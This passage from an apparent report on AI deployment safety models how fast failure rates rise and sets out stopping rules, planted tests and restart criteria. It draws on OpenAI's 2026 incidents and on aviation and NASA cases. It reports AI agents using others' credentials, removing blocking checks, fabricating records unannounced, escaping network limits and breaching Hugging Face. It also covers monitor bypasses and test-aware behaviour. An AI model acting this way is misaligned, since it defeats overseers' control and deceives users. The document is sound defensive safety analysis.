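| Fixed tests | Checking whether a new version is better or worse at a known problem | The model may recognise the test, and the tasks cover only problems somebody has already found |
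| Observation in training and use | Seeing how the model behaves on real work | Monitors miss some failures, rare ones take a long time to appear, and OpenAI's researchers don't work as its customers do |
| Auditing by AI agents that try to provoke failures | Finding serious failures too rare to appear in ordinary use | The agents look for failures on purpose, so they don't show how often failures happen otherwise |

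OpenAI also replays real conversations with a new model, using another model to simulate the tools' replies. The simulated replies sometimes contradict one another, which can reveal that the session is artificial. The auditing agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine notes that such findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

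For the example agent, the current failure rate should come from observation, and fixed tests should show whether an update has changed it. Auditing is the best guide to how high the rate could get. An average of the three results would not measure the current rate, the effect of an update or the worst case.

### What a rising rate costs

A *Poisson process* is the standard model for events that happen independently at random moments. If harms occur at a rate of λ(*t*) per day, and this rate may change, the expected number by day *T* is the area under the rate curve up to that day:

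Λ(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*.

The probability of at least one harm is 1 − exp(−Λ(*T*)). If harms come in groups, this formula no longer holds, but the area still gives the expected number of harms.

The example agent takes about 2.2 out-of-scope actions a day. If 0.25% of them get past all the safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those causes serious harm, the agent causes about 0.000056 serious harms a day. If that rate stayed constant, the budget of 0.01 would last 180 days.

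Now suppose the rate starts at the same value, λ₀, but doubles every *D* days. The area is

λ₀ × (*D* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1).

With a doubling time of 30 days, the agent exhausts its budget on day 71, and the full 90 days would cost 0.017.

A sudden jump is worse. Suppose the rate is constant until day 20, when a trick for getting past the monitor spreads. Only the filter still works, and it misses 5% of out-of-scope actions, so the joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to 5%. The budget would have lasted 180 days at the old rate, but the remaining 160 days' worth now lasts only eight days because the rate is 20 times as high.

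| Joint miss rate, starting at 0.25% | Expected serious harms in 90 days | Budget exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 30 days as the developer patches | 0.002 | Never |
| Constant | 0.005 | Day 180 |
| Doubles every 60 days | 0.009 | Day 97 |
| Doubles every 30 days | 0.017 | Day 71 |
| Jumps to 5% on day 20 | 0.079 | Day 28 |

When the failure rate doubles every 30 days, the last 30 days of a 90-day deployment carry more risk than the first 60, so ending the deployment early cuts the risk by a larger fraction than it cuts the time. After a jump in the rate, the speed of the repair matters most. If the developer restores the old rate within about four and a half days, the agent can still finish its 90 days within the budget.

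### Methods for estimating a changing rate

Reliability engineers have long tracked products that improve as their makers fix them. In the 1960s James Duane of General Electric plotted cumulative failure rates against operating time on logarithmic scales and found that they fell in roughly straight lines. Larry Crow later developed this into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which gave the *Crow–AMSAA model* its name. It is a Poisson process in which the expected number of failures by time *t* is

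*a* × *t*ᵇ.

Failures are becoming rarer if *b* is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. Suppose testers find 10 ways past a filter in 30 days, the developer patches each one, and the best estimate of *b* is 0.5. The model predicts about seven more in the next 60 days.

That prediction assumes that the testers keep searching in the same way and that improvement continues along the same smooth curve. This assumption is reasonable for planning testing and repair, but it fails when someone invents a new kind of attack. An update to the model also requires a new curve. A value of *b* below 1 may mean only that the testers have run out of ideas.

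*Discounting* makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. The developer gives old observations less weight, for example by halving their weight every 30 days. The estimate then follows gradual change but loses much of the evidence. At 2.2 out-of-scope actions a day, the weighted total never exceeds about 96 actions, and confirming the limit of 1 in 200 takes 600 or so. The developer could close the gap by staging about 12 more actions every day. A longer half-life would require fewer staged actions, but it would have to be about 187 days, twice as long as the deployment, for ordinary use alone to supply 600 actions' worth of evidence. With a half-life that long, old data would keep the estimate too low for months after a jump in the failure rate.

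Change detection tests directly for a jump in the failure rate. In the *cumulative sum* method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, staff keep a running total. They add points for each observation that fits a raised rate better than the normal rate and subtract points for each that fits the normal rate better, never letting the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a set level. If the normal rate is 0.25% and the raised rate is 5%, a joint miss adds about 3 points and a caught action subtracts about 0.05.

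The method works well when there is plenty of data, but joint misses are rare. After the jump on day 20, the example agent would produce one about every nine days, and the budget lasts eight days, so there is about a 40% chance that the budget runs out before a joint miss happens. Setting the alarm to sound at the first miss wouldn't solve this, and it would raise a false alarm in about 39% of 90-day deployments in which the rate hadn't changed. Staff may also learn of a joint miss only from a later audit, because by definition it got past the monitor. A useful alarm therefore has to track something that happens more often than the failure it guards against.

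The conservative Bayesian method, which can reduce the amount of testing, can also allow for drift. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the joint miss rate will stay at or below 0.25% for the whole deployment. The method then assumes that it is 0.25% if they are right. If they are wrong, they assume that the filter still works and the monitor catches nothing it misses, so the rate is 5% throughout. The expected number of serious harms is

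0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00975,

just inside the budget. If they are only 90% confident, it is 0.0145, well outside. A clean record so far can make them more confident about the present rate, but gives little information about a bypass that nobody has used yet.

Bev Littlewood and colleagues published a version in 2020 for cases where assessors believe a new system is at least as good as the one it replaces. This suits a model update, but the assessors have to justify their belief. The drop in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks shows that a newer model may be worse in some respect.

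The most cautious option is to assume the worst possible failure rate instead of estimating it. If the developer trusts only the filter, it has to assume a joint miss rate of 5% from the first day, and the agent may run for nine days, or 4,000 tasks, instead of 90 days. If it doesn't trust the filter either, the budget covers 200 tasks, less than half a day's work. This method needs no forecast, but it needs a ceiling that really holds, such as a login without permission to delete records, rather than a filter's test score. For most useful agents, assuming that everything fails would rule out release.

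Every method that relies on past data fails against an attacker who waits. Someone who has found a bypass gains little by using it in a small pilot, and may save it until the agent has more customers or access to payments. The safety record then keeps improving until the attack. An attacker can also use the bypass too rarely to trigger an alarm. A model that behaves well whenever its inputs resemble a test also makes past data misleading, whether or not the behavior is deceptive. The developer has to rely on the worst-case rate against such opponents, at least for the most serious harms, and use the other methods for changes that nobody is trying to hide.

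### What the limit has to include

A limit on expected harm therefore needs a time window and an assumption about how fast the failure rate could rise within it. For the example agent, the developer might allow 0.01 serious harms over 90 days, assuming the rate could double every 30 days. The safeguards would then need to start with a joint miss rate of about 1 in 670, rather than 1 in 200. With a joint miss rate of 1 in 400, the agent doesn't qualify for the planned deployment. The developer could improve the safeguards, end the deployment by day 71, or reduce the number of tasks from 40,000 to about 24,000.

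There seems to be no published growth rate for failures in a deployed agent, so the 30-day window would be a judgement. Experts' expectations are a poor guide. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A developer should choose a growth rate well above the one it expects, and shorten the window if it can't defend the choice.

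A growth rate doesn't account for a sudden jump in the miss rate, so the developer should reserve part of the budget for one. At a joint miss rate of 5%, the example agent causes about 0.0011 serious harms per day. If staff need three days to notice a bypass and close it, the reserve is about 0.0033. The rest of the budget lasts about 57 days if the ordinary miss rate doubles every 30 days.

The evidence also has to expire when the system changes. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of service. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from training to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. Its Frontier Governance Framework adds that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. For a known weakness,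 these tests should be mandatory after any new version of the model, new tool, new group of customers, changed setting or published bypass.

A developer should also test each update before installing it, and keep the old version running until the new one has passed. If the example agent's developer installs an update on day 40 and then takes ten days to test it, the developer has no current evidence about the joint miss rate during those days. At the worst-case rate of 5%, those ten days alone would use 0.011, more than the budget for the whole deployment.

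## Setting end dates, warning signs and stopping rules

A developer may find partway through a deployment that its safeguards are failing more often than it expected. By then customers rely on the system and pay for it, and the people who approved the release have reasons to defend their decision. *Stopping rules*, which are conditions that end or narrow the deployment as soon as they occur, are therefore easier to agree on before the deployment begins.

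### What to settle before release

The simplest stopping rule is an end date, after which permission to run the agent lapses unless somebody renews it. Software should enforce the date. For instance, the example agent's login to customers' systems could expire on day 90 (all of this agent's numbers are invented). If the agent runs until somebody objects, the deployment can continue only because the developer was too busy to review it. Customers need to know the date and have an alternative, such as an older model, because otherwise the disruption to them becomes an argument for renewal.

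For problems that appear before the end date, the developer chooses a few measurements and writes down the value of each at which it will narrow the deployment and the value at which it will stop it. It should also write down what narrowing means, such as halving the number of tasks or removing the system's permission to delete anything. A promise to "review the deployment if failures increase" doesn't specify the measurements, the values or the response.

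Anyone on call should be able to stop the agent without asking, and shouldn't be penalized for a false alarm. Restarting it should require approval from someone more senior. The example agent's customers lose some hours of work if it is stopped needlessly, but they may lose their records if it is stopped too late.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for research. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Two months earlier, before the Hugging Face breach, the staff on call had advised that a suspicious run didn't need to stop.

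### Why real failures come too late

A rule that stops the example agent only after a serious harm will nearly always let it run far past its limit. The agent's budget is 0.01 expected serious harms, so when it has used the whole budget, there is still only about a 1% chance that one has happened.

Counting the out-of-scope actions that get past both safeguards is better but still too slow. After the joint miss rate jumps to 5% on day 20, the expected number of misses in the eight days before the budget runs out is only 0.9, so staff may well have nothing to count.

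### Fifty planted tests a day

Staff can get more data by planting dangerous actions, such as a command to delete the records of a customer who doesn't exist. A planted action goes through the same filter and monitor as the agent's own actions but can't hurt anybody.

Suppose staff plant 50 of these a day, and the agent stops automatically if both safeguards miss three or more on the same day. At the normal joint miss rate of 0.25%, the expected number of misses is one every eight days, and three in a day are very rare. The rule would falsely stop about 2.5% of 90-day deployments. After the jump to 5%, the expected number is 2.5 misses a day, and the chance of at least three is about 46%. The probability that the rule stops the agent within five days is

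1 − (1 − 0.46)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

On average, the stop comes on the second or third day. Even if it comes on the fifth, the agent will have used only about two thirds of its budget. The chance that the budget runs out first is less than 1%, compared with about 40% if staff wait for a real miss.

The choice of three matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Misses in one day that stop the agent | Deployments stopped falsely | Jump caught within five days |
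|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 75% |

This rule is poor at detecting slow change. If the joint miss rate doubled to 0.5% on day 20 and stayed there, the rule would have only about a 13% chance of stopping the agent before day 90. The developer could also count misses over each 30-day period, in which staff plant 1,500 actions and expect three or four misses, and cut the agent's tasks to a quarter if the count reaches nine. This would cut tasks needlessly in about 4% of sound deployments. If the joint miss rate doubled every 30 days, the count would reach nine in one of the first two periods about 78% of the time. Cutting the tasks to a quarter on day 60 would still let the agent finish its 90 days within the budget.

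Planted actions test the safeguards but don't measure how often the agent itself goes out of scope. To measure that, staff can count the real out-of-scope actions that the safeguards catch, normally 15 or 16 a week. A rule to halve the agent's tasks when the weekly count reaches 28 would trigger falsely in about 4% of deployments, and would catch a doubling within a week about three quarters of the time. Together, the three rules would interrupt roughly one sound deployment in ten, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

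### What planted tests cannot show

The 95% figure assumes that the trick works as well on planted actions as on real ones. If it affects only one planted action in five, the safeguards miss about 1.2% of the planted actions instead of 5%. The chance of a stop within five days then falls from 95% to about 11%, although the real danger is the same. Staff should therefore model the planted actions on the agent's most recent real ones and add each newly published technique as soon as they hear of it, though they can't plant a technique that only an attacker knows.

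An AI monitor may also learn to recognise planted actions, perhaps because the invented customers have no history. It would then do better on the tests than on the agent's real work. Planted tests also don't measure how much damage a missed action does, so they can't correct the 1% guess in the example agent's budget.

If every alert went to the staff on call, about 96% would come from planted actions, and staff would soon assume that each new alert was a test. Most planted actions should therefore test only the software. A few should reach the staff unannounced and count as missed if nobody acts on them in time.

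### How quickly OpenAI could stop its own models

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures give some idea of how long it takes to notice a problem and act on it. In September, a model in training got around the limits on its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to see when its new monitoring would have raised an alert. In November, it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The times below are OpenAI's own figures.

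| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| September: from reaching the internet to the alert | Within 15 minutes |
| September: from the alert to a person reviewing it | 3 minutes |
| September: from a person acknowledging the alert to the stop | About 2.5 hours |
| Replay of July: from leaving the sandbox to the alert | About 30 minutes |
| Replay of July: from the alert to the breach of Hugging Face | More than 30 hours |
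| Control Room: from the instruction to the end of the model's output | At most 35 seconds |

Most of the delay in September came after someone had seen the alert. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. If the 30-minute rule from August covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

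Control Room removes one cause of that delay. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that before a model's servers answer any request from a job, they check with Control Room that the job still has permission. They refuse the request if the job has lost its permission or if Control Room is unavailable. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on code that individual researchers write and often change. Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's customer products have separate ways to take a model down.

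The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor has decided to stop the job. If the alert takes 15 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, the whole response takes about 46 minutes, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that. Automating the decision saves much more time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

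Whether a 46-minute response is fast enough depends on the harm. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours, so a response in 46 minutes would have interrupted most of it. But if an agent deletes a customer's records in a few seconds, a stopping rule can only limit how many other customers lose theirs.

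The example agent's developer would gain more from planting extra tests than from building a faster switch, because detection is slower than stopping. Noticing the jump in the miss rate takes about two days, which uses more than 20% of the budget at the raised rate, while a stop that takes 2.5 hours uses about 1%.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September times because OpenAI knew what had happened in July when it designed the new monitoring. The replay shows that the monitoring would catch that attack, but doesn't show that it would catch a different one or that staff would act on the alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many false alerts led to a stop. METR is to assess OpenAI's monitoring under an agreement that, ITPro reports, gives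 four outside groups access to the company's internal systems.

CIOL also points out that the process running a job may continue after the model's output stops. A deletion script that a deployed agent has already started could therefore keep running, so stopping the agent should also cancel its logins.

A system that checks permission at every request could also enforce an end date by letting the permission expire. OpenAI already links every research job that uses agents to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer could apply the same principle to released products by giving each approval an expiry date.

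### What should allow a restart

OpenAI stopped in September because its model reached the live internet, which its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do. The company considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but the argument for continuing no longer held. Any developer can use the failure of an assumption in its safety case as a stopping rule, which is better than waiting for damage.

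OpenAI abandoned the model involved and set two conditions for resuming other training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day halt.

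Finding new flaws is a sign that the search was serious, but outsiders could not confirm that the repairs worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they hadn't verified this. A company that is losing ground to competitors during a pause, as OpenAI says it was, has a reason to accept weak evidence, so it should choose the test for restarting in advance.

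For the example agent, the developer should first find out why the monitor failed. Someone who didn't make the repair should then write and try variations of the trick. Next, the developer should test both safeguards together. Safeguards restored to their original rate of joint misses would usually fail the test of 600 actions without a joint miss, and staff would be tempted to repeat the test until the safeguards passed. A test of 4,000 varied actions that allows up to 12 joint misses gives similar confidence, and the restored safeguards would pass it about 79% of the time.

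Restarting the agent shouldn't reset its budget. If the rule stops the agent two days after the jump, the agent has used about a third of its 0.01 budget. The rest would last about 120 days at the old rate, which is enough to finish, but after a second jump of the same kind, what remains might not be enough. The agent should also return in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time.

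### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Aviation has careful rules for flying with broken equipment, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of keeping a known weakness in service. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. The order didn't mention MCAS by name, but the instructions told pilots how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that MCAS was using.

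In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a software change, a fleet it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes. That is about one every three years over the fleet's life of roughly 45 years. The estimate assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Only a few hundred were in service, so by a rough calculation the same estimate implied about a 1% chance of a crash in the next three months. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut the power to the motor but couldn't turn the control wheel by hand, and they apparently switched the power back on. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China,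 the European Union and others had done so.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed 737 MAX pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without testing how they would cope with the many alarms a failed sensor sets off. A year later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing and the FAA in its final report of gambling with public safety by keeping the aircraft in service after the first crash.

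An AI developer could easily repeat several of these errors. The interim safeguard was a person, whose assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 was largely a guess. If the true rate had been 1 in 10, a simple calculation would have given about 150 crashes instead of 15. Before relying on users to catch an agent's bad actions until a fix is ready, a developer should plant some bad actions and measure how many the users catch.

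The permission to fly also depended on the fix. When the software took longer than planned, the aircraft kept flying because no one was required to ground them on a fixed date and argue the case again. The short interval also made the risk look small. A 1% risk over three months may seem tolerable if the estimate is right, but the first crash had just shown that one set of assumptions about pilots was wrong.

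The Boeing case differs from AI deployment in other ways. Boeing's engineers knew what was wrong and how to correct it, but the developer of a model with a known weakness may have no fix to wait for, which makes an end date more important for AI. An AI developer also has less excuse for delay. Grounding an airliner strands passengers and requires regulators in many countries to act, while a developer can withdraw a hosted model on its own within minutes and often offer an older one instead. But the developer can't count on a first accident to alert it, because a customer using an agent may take months to notice a leaked file, whereas a plane crash is impossible to overlook.

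### How exceptions become routine

A temporary permission can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas reached one and damaged it. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and approved further flights. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

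Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and that each decision looked reasonable compared with the last one. In 1985, after gas had burned through a main seal, NASA made the problem a formal barrier to launch. It then waived the barrier for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a seal failed and all seven people on board died.

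Vaughan's account plays down commercial and political pressure, which other writers consider more important. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because of the cold, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. That looks more like pressure than habit. Unlike pressure on one evening, though, Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted damage.

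The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the example agent finishes its first 90 days without a serious harm, and its developer renews the deployment because of that record. The record is almost worthless as evidence that the safeguards meet the limit, because an agent whose safeguards miss 5% of out-of-scope actions, ten times the limit, would have about a 90% chance of the same result. Even an agent with no safeguards would have about a 14% chance. The second renewal will seem safer than the first, and by the fourth the developer may have forgotten that it approved the agent as an exception.

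Three rules make this harder:

- No permission renews itself. Whoever wants an extension has to write a new case with current test results, and "no incidents so far" doesn't count as one.
- Each extension needs a more senior signature than the last. If the head of the product approved the first 90 days, the chief executive approves the next, and a board committee the one after that.
- The company keeps a count of all its open exceptions, with the age of each, and the board sees it.

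Under a fixed scheme of signing authority, only the size of the risk decides who signs, but the second rule also counts the age of the exception. That rule would have helped at NASA, where the officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch didn't know the recent history of the seals. Airlines have a similar limit and can extend a repair deadline for most equipment only once on their own authority.

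Counting the exceptions can reveal that the same few people answer the alarms for all ten of them, which no single application would show. This can happen even when each exception is within its own limits.

Following these rules can become routine. NASA's waivers were signed, and a board committee with 40 applications may approve them all in an afternoon. A cap on exceptions helps, such as allowing a new one only when the company closes an old one. The developer should also treat any change to a stopping rule as a new exception. After a false alarm, somebody will suggest raising the example agent's threshold from three misses a day to four. This will sound like a small adjustment, but it cuts the chance of catching the jump within five days from 95% to 75%, so a senior person should have to approve it.
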